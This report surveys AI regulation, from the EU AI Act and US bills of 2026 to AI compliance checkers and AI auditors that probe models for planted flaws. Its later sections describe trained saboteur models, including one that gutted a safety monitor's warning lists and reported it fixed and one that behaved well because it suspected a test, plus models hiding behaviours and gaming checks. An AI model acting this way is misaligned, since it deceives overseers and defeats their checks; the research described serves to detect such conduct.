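The European Union's AI Act is the best-documented case of legislators having to revise their guesses about AI. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 and sorted AI systems mainly by what people use them for. The Act bans some uses and puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of products that the EU already regulates or systems intended for one of eight listed areas, such as education and the administration of justice. The Commission modeled the Act on product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product meets the requirements before selling it. This approach works much better for a program built to grade exams than for a chatbot, which can grade exams, write poems and give legal advice.

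OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. National governments had already begun to discuss general-purpose AI, but ChatGPT made it one of the main disputes. The final Act contains separate rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for providers of models that pose "systemic risk", meaning roughly those as capable as the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can change that number without a new law.

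A voluntary code of practice fills in the Act's details, and regulators presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess four named dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code also requires open-ended testing for unlisted abilities and a safety margin for uncertainty and future improvements, according to Gardhouse and colleagues. Both requirements allow for risks that the code's drafters did not anticipate.

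The Act became law in August 2024, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that its drafters tacitly assumed three things: that a system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks then stay fairly stable, and that each company in the chain has a distinct role. All three assumptions are harder to maintain for agents. In one experiment, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in its office. Claude found suppliers and stocked drinks that people wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and offered to deliver products in person. An improved version did much better at Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal, where it gave away a PlayStation and ordered live fish. Certifying the system on its results at Anthropic would have given little assurance about how it would perform at the Journal.

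Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act's performance requirements fit agents poorly too. High-risk systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, which presupposes a correct answer. But an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance has to weigh efficiency, fairness and local priorities, and often no single decision is correct. The researchers make a similar criticism of the article on human oversight. Enforcement is also split between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, so an agent that crosses their jurisdictions could delay action by both.

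Parts of the Act have held up even though nobody foresaw agents. Its definition of an AI system mentions "varying levels of autonomy" and possible adaptation after deployment, and it covers most agents without amendment. The list of high-risk uses has caused more trouble because an agent's intended use is hard to specify. For a while it was unclear whether a provider could escape the heaviest duties simply by describing its agent as intended for something else. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a disclaimer is not enough if high-risk uses remain feasible and reasonably foreseeable. The drafters did better with broad wording than with a list of predicted uses, but companies had to wait years to find out what the broad wording meant.

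The timetable has also slipped. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even the December 2027 date is more than six and a half years after the Commission's proposal. Better forecasts would not have saved much of that time, because negotiation took three years and the technical standards companies were supposed to follow came late.

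### Tools that need less foresight

A rule can specify a result and leave the method to the company. Hadfield and Clark give examples such as the share of fraudulent transactions that a bank approves, or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. The rule still applies if the cars' software changes completely. But outcome-based rules work only for harms that are frequent enough to count. Suppose human drivers cause about one death per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive roughly 300 million miles without a death before a regulator could be 95% confident that it was at least as safe. (At the human rate, the chance of getting that far without a death is e^(−3), or 5%.) Regulators have no useful rate to measure for a catastrophe that should never happen.

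Approval before release puts the burden on the developer. Drug regulators approve some medicines whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials show that they work and are safe enough. The regulator needs a good test and a standard for passing it. For AI, both the test and the regulator's capacity are often weak. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, examined a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate a model before release. CAISI could not block the model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The review would therefore bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. Approval also applies only to the system the regulator tested, and an agent with new tools may be a rather different system.

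The US government already has something close to an approval system. In July, Hess (2026) described a plan for voluntary review before release in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, and asked whether the review would really be voluntary. By October, Conner (2026) was calling it de facto licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The administration had not published the framework, so the public could not tell which models it covered. Setting up this system did not require much foresight, but outsiders will find it hard to criticize or improve a standard that is secret.

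Incident reporting lets regulators learn from events they did not expect. California's SB 53, for example, makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols and report the most critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers, as the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* explains. But whoever defines an incident still has to guess which events will matter. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares California's law and New York's RAISE Act with the federal draft of June 2026. The draft did not require actual harm, so it would have caught more near misses. Unlike the state laws, though, it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring.

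Incident reports can change the law. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new rules on containing models after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Aviation safety has improved this way over the decades, through lessons learned from each crash. The method is bad for harms so severe that a society must prevent even the first occurrence.

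Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it. This moves the job of anticipating harm from officials to developers, who know more and can act sooner. It works less well when the harm exceeds what the company could pay. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. Spending $100 million on a precaution that removed the risk would therefore be a bad investment for the company, even though society would benefit. The form of liability also matters, because under negligence law a court usually asks whether the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm, and a developer could answer that nobody can foresee what AI will do. Strict liability, which does not depend on fault, largely removes that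 defence.

Rules that expire force legislators to reconsider them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would have overridden certain state AI laws for three years. Choosing an expiry date still requires a small forecast. At its current growth rate, METR's time horizon would increase about a thousandfold in three years. A rule that lapsed when models reached a measured level of ability would avoid guessing the date. If Congress had not acted in time, the states would have regained their powers under the June draft, whereas an expiring safety rule would leave nothing in its place.

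All of these tools need some foresight, if only to decide what to measure or report. But this means knowing what kinds of harm to watch for, which is much easier than predicting which model will cause them and when. Premise 2 is therefore too strong for most regulation. It is closest to the truth for sudden, irreversible harms, where counting accidents, learning from incidents and suing afterwards all come too late, and approval depends on tests that may not exist yet.

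### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark's proposal combines several of these tools. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They think governments lack the technical ability to write detailed rules for AI. But they don't want industry to write them either, because many of the choices are about values, such as how much unemployment or unfairness to accept in return for efficiency. They want people whom voters can remove from office to make those choices.

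Under their proposal, a government sets the outcome, such as a maximum rate of fraud or a ban on unjustified discrimination in hiring. Private regulators apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve it. AI companies and businesses that use AI must buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government audits their results and can withdraw a licence. A regulator might, for instance, build machine-learning tools that regularly sample a bank's transactions and check how its AI systems perform. It could work in many countries if it obtained a licence in each, and governments could recognize each other's approvals.

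Hadfield and Clark thus give AI overseers a role without giving them authority over the aims. Their proposal also copes fairly well with unexpected developments, since a private regulator can change its methods quickly, without waiting for a legislature. In a 2024 Wall Street Journal essay, Schmidt, who says humans cannot police AI, called for a similar market in AI testing companies.

Companies may choose the most lenient regulator. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to assess their mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and the agencies gave many bad securities top grades. Government audits are supposed to prevent this, but the market was justified on the grounds that governments lack expertise, and they would need some of that expertise to audit a regulator's results. Audits also face the measurement problem, since a regulator that had overlooked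 a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe would pass nearly every year. Hadfield and Clark accept that the model will not suit all circumstances.

The most advanced models may be one of the exceptions. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a private industry built from scratch. A private regulator with only five customers might lose a fifth of its income if one left, which gives it a strong reason to be lenient. Private regulation looks more promising in hiring and banking, where there are thousands of customers and the harms are frequent and countable.

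### The US bills of late 2026

The July version of Rep. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would have the government license independent organizations to verify developers' safety work, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, argued that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", and preferred a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world outcomes.

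Two stronger proposals have followed it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised bill. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
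| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers |
| Main control | Binding safety standards, with power to block a release | A licence before any release | Power to block, without binding federal standards |
| Status in early December 2026 | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December | Revised without its original Republican co-author |

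None of the bills is law. The Democrats will take control of Congress in January, which improves their chances, but a president who opposes regulation could still veto the bills.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act evidently do not think humans must predict AI's development before regulating it. According to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the Act would combine incident reporting, civil penalties, and emergency authority to stop models that pose an immediate danger, and Jacobs calls it "built to adapt as the technology changes". People would run all three. The Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

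Most proposals address the pacing problem by trying to speed up the regulator, but the bill's most unusual provision would let the regulator slow down the technology. CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The bill also has a pacing problem, because although its emergency powers would start almost at once, most other measures would wait 18 months, enough time for METR's time horizon to double five times at the current rate.

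### Waiting until a system is shown to be safe

The foresight premise also supports a conclusion that Friedman and Mundie do not draw. If nobody can anticipate what a system will do, and it might do something terrible, then nobody should build or release it until its developer has shown that it is safe. This precautionary argument also depends on the claim that a mistake would do more harm than a delay, while the argument for AI overseers depends on the claim that the overseers will work. For a system that might help somebody make a biological weapon, the claim about harm seems easier to defend.

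A version of this pre-release check is already in force under the EU's code of practice. A developer that finds a model's risks unacceptable must restrict its deployment or hold it back, add safeguards and assess it again. The MONITOR Act would apply the same idea to every advanced model through licensing. Checking at release is sometimes too late because a company can use a dangerous model internally first, so the SAFE AI Act would also have evaluators test models before internal use.

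The foresight premise, taken literally, would make the standard "not until it is safe" impossible to meet, because any demonstration of safety uses tests to predict future behaviour, and the premise implies that such predictions are worthless. The standard's defenders need the weaker claim that nobody can anticipate the system yet, and that testing or a cautious, gradual release could change that. Waiting also deprives people of whatever good the system would have done.

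The usual reply is that competition makes restraint hard to maintain. Suppose two companies would each prefer that both wait rather than both release their models. Each would most like to release while the other waits, and least like to wait while the other releases. Each then does better by releasing, whatever the other does, so both release. Countries can end up in the same position, which is why Mundie called a shutdown a lost cause unless it binds everyone.

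Competitive pressure is a strong argument against relying on one company's restraint but a weaker one against a law. A national rule removes the advantage of rushing among the companies it covers, although foreign rivals remain. Many people at AI companies seem to want such a rule. The Office of Rep. Whitesides cites *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. The request implies that those tools are not ready, so it is some evidence for both sides.

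Competition is a problem for AI overseers as well. A trust adjudicator that refuses profitable actions puts its owner at a disadvantage against a rival without one, and a country that requires strict adjudicators may lose business to a country that doesn't. So Mundie's plan, like a pause, would need a binding rule. Governments might find the plan easier to agree on than a pause, because refusing a few actions costs a company far less than withholding the whole product. That advantage shrinks if the adjudicator often refuses harmless actions, and it matters little if the adjudicator allows dangerous ones.

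## AI that judges compliance from documents

Most ways of regulating AI require someone to decide whether a particular system obeys a particular rule. The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to assess the system's compliance before selling it. Assessors rely heavily on the technical documentation, which describes how the provider built and tested the system. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that assessing one system can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. Much of the work is reading, which language models do quickly and cheaply.

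The model receives the text of a legal rule, a short description of the system and the developer's documentation. It compares the documentation with the rule's requirements, then returns a score with written reasons. Checking all the documentation against entire laws takes many such comparisons. *PASTA* (2026), a system that checks model cards (standard summaries of a model's design and limits) against five laws, starts with 4,907 pairs, each made up of a card section and a legal article. A filter removes irrelevant pairs, leaving 2,204.

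One of Marino and colleagues' test cases is SafeRoute, a fictional program that predicts traffic hazards. Article 10 of the Act requires, among other things, representative training data. According to SafeRoute's documentation, suburban and low-income areas have about 35% of the roads but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the program's risk scores for incidents there were 17% too low on average. The developer adjusted the model and warned users, but could not get the missing data. Three legal experts scored SafeRoute's compliance at 2, 3 and 3 out of 5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it a 3, on the grounds that the developer had found and documented the bias but not resolved it. One of the experts gave similar reasoning.

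### The AIReg-Bench experiment

Companies rarely publish documentation of this kind, so Marino and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to write 120 excerpts. The model generated descriptions of fictional high-risk systems for eight uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and emergency dispatch. For each system, it then generated ways to violate one of five articles of the Act and wrote documentation that showed the flaw without stating it explicitly. The articles cover risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance.

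The six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high). They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real documentation, and the median rating was 4 out of 5. Ten language models then did the same task under nearly the same instructions, but only the humans could look things up.

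The main measure of agreement is the weighted kappa, which compares a model's scores with the median expert's:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between the scores) / (average squared gap after shuffling the model's scores at random)

Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance gives about 0. Because of the squaring, one three-point error counts as much as nine one-point errors. A made-up example with four excerpts shows the effect:

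| | A | B | C | D | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | |
| Model with one small error | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.90 |
| Model with one large error | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Model that is always a point too lenient | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.71 |

The lenient model puts the excerpts in exactly the right order, so a measure that looked only at rank would give it full marks.

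The real scores were as follows:

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as median expert | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
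| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the median expert on 113 of the 120 excerpts. OpenAI's o3 mini resembles the lenient model in the example. Leniency is the worse fault for a regulator because a score that is too high can let an unlawful system onto the market, while one that is too low only leads to a second look. Instructing GPT-4o to be harsh cut its average excess from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also lowered its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. Its kappa fell to 0.654 without the text of the articles, which suggests that the model was applying the rule and not just rewarding documents that sounded responsible.

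The experts often disagreed. One credit-scoring excerpt, for example, received scores of 1, 5 and 5. The experts' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar scale for several raters. Leaving out two annotators, one unusually strict and one unusually generous, raises the figure to 0.786.

The figures 0.863 and 0.651 do not show that Gemini is more reliable than the annotators, because the median of three scores smooths out individual quirks and is therefore easier to match than one person's score. Marino and colleagues also ran a fairer test on 60 excerpts, checking whether a model could replace one of three annotators without being further from the other two's scores than that annotator was. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. So the best model was about as good as one of these annotators, most of whom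 were not qualified lawyers. Courts had not yet interpreted the Act, so there was no more authoritative answer to compare the scores with.

Results on a looser task were much worse. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) had language models compare AI safety policy documents. Their scores on a five-point scale differed from the human scores by one to two points on average, although the humans agreed closely with each other. The study suggests that the models lacked examples and a detailed scoring guide.

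### Newer models and public checkers

AIReg-Bench dates from September 2025, and stronger models have since replaced the ones it tested. The nearest recent evidence is *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), which tested eight AI assistants on 110 questions about the Act. GPT-5.5, with a search tool for the Act's text, answered 89% fully correctly. Its score hardly changed when a simulated user objected that the answer might be invented. Only two of the five assistants built for regulatory work beat all three general-purpose systems overall.

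Virgolin and colleagues tested knowledge of the Act, but a model can know the Act well and still miss a violation in a long file. Their test also covered the Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July changed some deadlines and added prohibitions. An assistant working from the old text would now give some companies the wrong dates.

Many companies use much cruder tools. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 public checkers, one of which had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026. Only two use AI. One of these, a chatbot, wrongly classified a system as prohibited, then changed its answer to high-risk after the user objected. Most of the others are questionnaires that accept whatever the user enters. Ten of the 12 cover the Act's bans and its definition of high-risk systems, but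 only four or five cover each duty that requires evidence to check, such as data governance and cybersecurity. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on these checkers may create a "false sense of compliance".

### What the documents leave out

An excerpt written to show one flaw under one article is easier to assess than a real file, where the relevant facts may be hundreds of pages apart. Compliance professionals also told Marino and colleagues that a real assessment involves long exchanges with technical staff, whereas AIReg-Bench involves only a single reading.

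The benchmark also leaves out dishonest documentation, because its instructions for generating violations excluded those that came from "lies or missing details". SafeRoute's developer discloses the damaging figures. A less honest developer could omit them, and a model or a lawyer reading only the file would have little reason to object. A human inspector, however, can demand the data and interview the engineers. An AI overseer could perhaps do this too if it had legal access, but AIReg-Bench provides no evidence about that.

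Even an accurate document can become out of date. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) gives the example of a financial advice chatbot that looks up answers in a collection of documents. Three weeks after the chatbot is assessed, the company rebuilds the collection, and the rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody orders a new assessment because the model has not changed, so the file still lists the old rate.

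Some behaviour never gets into the documents. *Major AI Models Consistently Break EU Regulations, Study Shows* (Chandler, 2026) describes how the Aithos Research Foundation, a Dutch nonprofit, tested leading models in scenarios governed by EU law. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, complied in only 54% of them. An assessor who read only the paperwork could easily have missed these failures.

### Turning legal standards into machine checks

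A program that reads documents can include reasons and uncertainty in its assessment, but software that automatically blocks a release needs a definite pass or fail. Article 15 of the Act requires "appropriate levels" of accuracy and robustness without specifying numbers.

Paul and Nandy's solution is to make the company declare a threshold and justify it by its own documented baseline and a minimum drawn from the state of the art. The software records the choice with the test result. To test for bias, it sends the chatbot the same request several times with a different demographic detail each time, then checks whether the answers differ on eight measured features. The full system has 43 such checks. In trials on two companies' systems, it found everything that a manual audit had found, including three violations serious enough for penalties, with about 75% less labour. That is encouraging,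 although the comparison cannot reveal what both of them missed.

A declared number is easier to challenge than an auditor's unspoken judgement. But if companies choose the numbers, they partly write their own legal standard, and a court may later decide that "appropriate" meant something stricter. Automation also favours what is easy to check. For example, one of Paul and Nandy's checks confirms that the developer of the underlying model has supplied a machine-readable summary of its training data, but it is much harder to establish whether the summary is accurate.

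Legislators sometimes use vague wording deliberately, so that a judge can take account of circumstances they never listed. This is partly why the Act's broad definition of an AI system could cover agents. A fixed threshold gives up some of that flexibility for certainty.

### Compliance throughout a system's life

Some researchers would automate the repairs as well as the assessment. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that AI systems have become too large and change too often for periodic human assessment, since a system may be different by the time the assessors finish. They propose two linked programs, which they call the Inspector and the Mechanic:

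1. The Inspector examines current information about the system, including its data, logs and documentation.
2. If it finds a violation, it sends the Mechanic a diagnosis, such as the faulty dataset and the provision it breaks.
3. The Mechanic repairs the system, perhaps by removing bad data and retraining the model.
4. The Inspector checks again, and the loop continues until it finds no violation. If the loop never ends, the software can pause the system.

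This would deal with the chatbot whose error rate doubled, if the Inspector receives up-to-date and truthful information. Marino and Lane acknowledge that verifying information from untrusted suppliers, sometimes without direct access to the data or model, is an open problem. They also accept that grey areas in the law would threaten the whole project, because software cannot be scored on questions that have no right answer.

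Another weakness of the loop is that it stops the first time the Inspector passes the system. Suppose the Inspector passes a faulty system one time in ten, and the Mechanic keeps making changes that do not fix the fault. If the Inspector's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of the first ten versions is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The loop therefore tends to select versions whose faults the Inspector cannot detect.

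A company can do the same thing on purpose. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could manipulate their documentation to get a favourable assessment. If the regulator's model is publicly available, a developer can test many drafts on its own copy and file the one that scores best, without improving the product. Surprise inspections of the underlying system would make this harder. Keeping the model secret would too, but it would also make it harder for an honest company to find out what it did wrong. Marino and Lane suggest that a regulator or auditor could own the Inspector while the developer owns the Mechanic. That provides an outside check, but a Mechanic with unlimited access to the Inspector could still learn what passes.

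### Cheap compliance and trigger clauses

The old objection that regulation costs too much to comply with becomes weaker if AI can do most compliance work. In *Toward Compliance Zero*, Ohm (2025) predicts that AI will bring the cost of compliance so close to zero that legislators can disregard it for most rules. He includes the cost of paperwork, legal interpretation and coordination, but not the cost of changing the product, which is often what companies mind most. An AI could write SafeRoute's report for a few cents, but collecting the missing suburban data would still cost money.

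Ohm expects that ambiguous rules and rules that require people to consult each other will be hard to automate. He also worries that cheap compliance will tempt legislators to write laws too complicated for people to understand. AI may also add to what the law requires. In a copyright case, a Hamburg trial court held that website terms in ordinary language could count as a "machine readable" ban on data collection, because language models can now read them.

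O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect more of the cost of compliance to remain after automation. For example, software can't shorten a mandatory six-month delay before release. The two lawyers place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over how strictly to regulate AI, but both see a use for an "automatability trigger", a clause that brings a rule into force only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply.

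Their example is a law against exporting, without permission, models that would make it much easier for a novice to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect a month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models with at most 1% false positives and 1% false negatives. The tool would also have to produce a summary that people could review, and be available to every regulated company for at most $10,000 per evaluation. Small companies would therefore have an affordable way to comply before the law took effect, and software firms would know that a market for such tools was coming.

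O'Keefe and Frazier themselves point out the main danger, that the harmful ability may arrive before the tool that detects it. The law would then stay dormant just when people needed it. They add that a malicious developer could use the tool's verdicts as a training signal to build the kind of model the law is meant to control.

The error rates would also be hard to confirm. To be 95% sure that the tool misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the Secretary would need to see it catch all of about 300 known examples (0.99^300 is about 0.05). Presumably nobody has 300 such models. The clause requires only a reasonable judgement, so the Secretary could accept weaker evidence, but the law's start date would then depend more on an official's opinion of the tool than on its measured accuracy.

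## AI that tests other models before release

A developer can't document behaviour it has never seen. Finding that behaviour requires testing the model, and AI auditors now do much of this work. Their hardest task is finding out whether a model has goals or habits that its developer did not intend. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues call this an alignment audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

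### How an AI auditor works

Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic has made freely available, combines three language models: an auditor that runs the tests, a target (the model under test) and a judge that scores the result. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, used it to find out, among other things, whether coding agents cheat when a task is impossible. Such a test goes roughly like this:

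1. A researcher tells the auditor which behaviour to look for, such as rigging a program's checks instead of admitting that the task can't be done.
2. The auditor writes a scenario with a user, a project and a set of software tools.
3. The target starts work. The auditor plays the user and makes up the output of every command, so none of the files need exist. It can add pressure or change course in response to what the target does. Slater and colleagues allowed 60 turns.
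4. The judge reads the transcript and scores the behaviour from 1 to 10.
5. After many such conversations, people receive average scores and a summary, and can read the worst transcripts themselves.

Bloom, a narrower tool that Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* announced in December 2025, measures how often a model shows one behaviour. A researcher names the behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios to test for it. Other auditors also examine the internal activity of the model being tested, if the developer gives them access. For example, a sparse autoencoder splits this activity into many components, some of which correspond to recognizable topics, and the auditor can look for topics that should not be active.

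### Experiments with planted flaws

To measure how good an auditor is, researchers need models whose flaws they already know. So they train a flaw into a model, give the model to the auditor without describing the flaw, and count how often the auditor finds it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested three AI agents that audit other models. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that investigated a model's hidden flaw, one that wrote tests for a given behaviour, and one that held hundreds of probing conversations in parallel. Of the second agent's tests, 88% measured what they were supposed to. The investigator had the hardest job because it had to identify the root cause of the misbehaviour as well as the behaviour itself. TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment* gives its success rates.

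Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, opposition to AI regulation and secret political loyalties, into versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. For each behaviour, they combined two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model not to confess when asked, which made 56 models. The auditor questions a model, keeps a log and then makes up to ten guesses at the planted behaviour, succeeding if any is right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

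*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real audit before release. The team trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two benign versions. Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A human researcher who did not know which models were which then had two hours to sort them.

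| Auditor | Task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 investigator, one run | Find a flaw and its root cause | 10–13% |
| The same, combining many runs | Find a flaw and its root cause | 42% |
| Anthropic's 2025 conversation agent | Find planted behaviours | 7 of 10 |
| AuditBench, conversation only | Name the planted behaviour | About 37% |
| AuditBench, best tools | Name the planted behaviour | Over 50% |
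| Petri alone | Expose saboteurs | 1 of 3 |
| Petri with a human researcher | Expose saboteurs | 3 of 3 |

The auditors did well on flaws that appear in nearly every conversation, such as flattery, and poorly on flaws that need a particular trigger. One AuditBench model gives glowing feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else, so an auditor that never claims to work at Anthropic misses the flaw.

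Running the same auditor again helps only if its failures are independent. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, 20 runs would have a 94% chance of at least one success. But AuditBench's basic auditor failed in every run on some of the models that oppose AI regulation, and more runs would presumably have failed too. A different tool, which answers questions about the tested model's internal activity, raised the success rate on one group of these models from 0% to 88%.

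Better tools did not always help, however. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditors could get the answer wrong even when a tool turned up clear evidence. Auditors often used a good tool only five or ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. They also followed false leads, or saw the planted behaviour but treated it as incidental.

Petri had a similar difficulty with Treutlein and colleagues' three saboteurs. Its summary exposed only the most destructive one, which had to repair a crashing safety monitor but instead emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem fixed. The other two also committed obvious sabotage, and Petri's notes on individual transcripts almost always recorded it. That evidence was lost when Petri combined thousands of transcripts, because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in many small ways. The researcher found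 the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the released Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much less, and that Petri alone would have caught all three saboteurs if they had been compared with that model.

#### False alarms

These success rates are hard to interpret because AuditBench doesn't report a false alarm rate. When an auditor makes ten different guesses and one is right, the other nine don't affect the score, whether they describe real habits of the model or imaginary ones. That difference would matter a good deal to a regulator who had to investigate all ten.

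The sabotage experiment included two benign models. The researcher put the chance of sabotage below 50% for both of them and above 97% for each saboteur, so there were no false alarms. But two models are too few to show that the false alarm rate is low. An auditor that wrongly flagged 77% of benign models would still clear both about one time in twenty.

### Planted and natural flaws

A planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Researchers usually plant one distinct behaviour, and the auditor knows there is something to find. The saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' experiment had not been trained to hide their sabotage. On AuditBench, auditors found planted flaws much more easily when models had learned them from invented documents rather than sample conversations. Accidental flaws come from neither source, so it is hard to say which result is the better guide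 to how easily auditors would find them.

The benchmark may also make auditors look worse than they are, because some of the flaws they miss may hardly be present in the models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that all 56 models showed their planted behaviours well above the normal rate. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) applied a stricter standard to 13 AuditBench models, and only seven met it. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its answers to prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B model did.

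Nobody has a list of a real model's flaws to check an audit against, so researchers can only compare scores, which depend heavily on the set-up. When Slater and colleagues let the auditor read records of the target's performance on a related benchmark, the average cheating score in one pairing of auditor and target rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A summary of the benchmark, without the records, produced most of the increase. Giving the auditor a real codebase as inspiration lowered the score, in one pairing from 4.8 to 1.3. If a law banned models that score above 3, the same model could pass or fail depending on what the auditor had read.

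Slater and colleagues often used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as their auditor, and OpenAI's safeguards blocked many of the tests of harmful requests as a possible cybersecurity risk. A regulator that relied on an AI company's model as its auditor might also have this problem, because the company's filters could block its tests.

### Models that recognize a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. One of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteur models shows how this could work. In a Petri scenario, an employee pressed the model to release another AI system without authorization. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned its hidden goal of sabotage, considered whether the situation was "real or a test", and noted that refusing in a test might earn it more freedom for sabotage later. It then refused, and an auditor who saw only the refusal would have rated it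 well.

That model wrote its suspicion down, but another might not. Petri's judges also rate how aware a target seems of being tested, and in Slater and colleagues' experiments most of these ratings were at the bottom of the scale. The targets may not have noticed the test, or they may have noticed without saying so. Anthropic tried to make scenarios more realistic in Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, but its *Risk Report* (2026) still lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluation may be more common than the company believes.

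In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), newer Claude models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to improved training or to the models' awareness of being tested. Scores alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict the same good scores.

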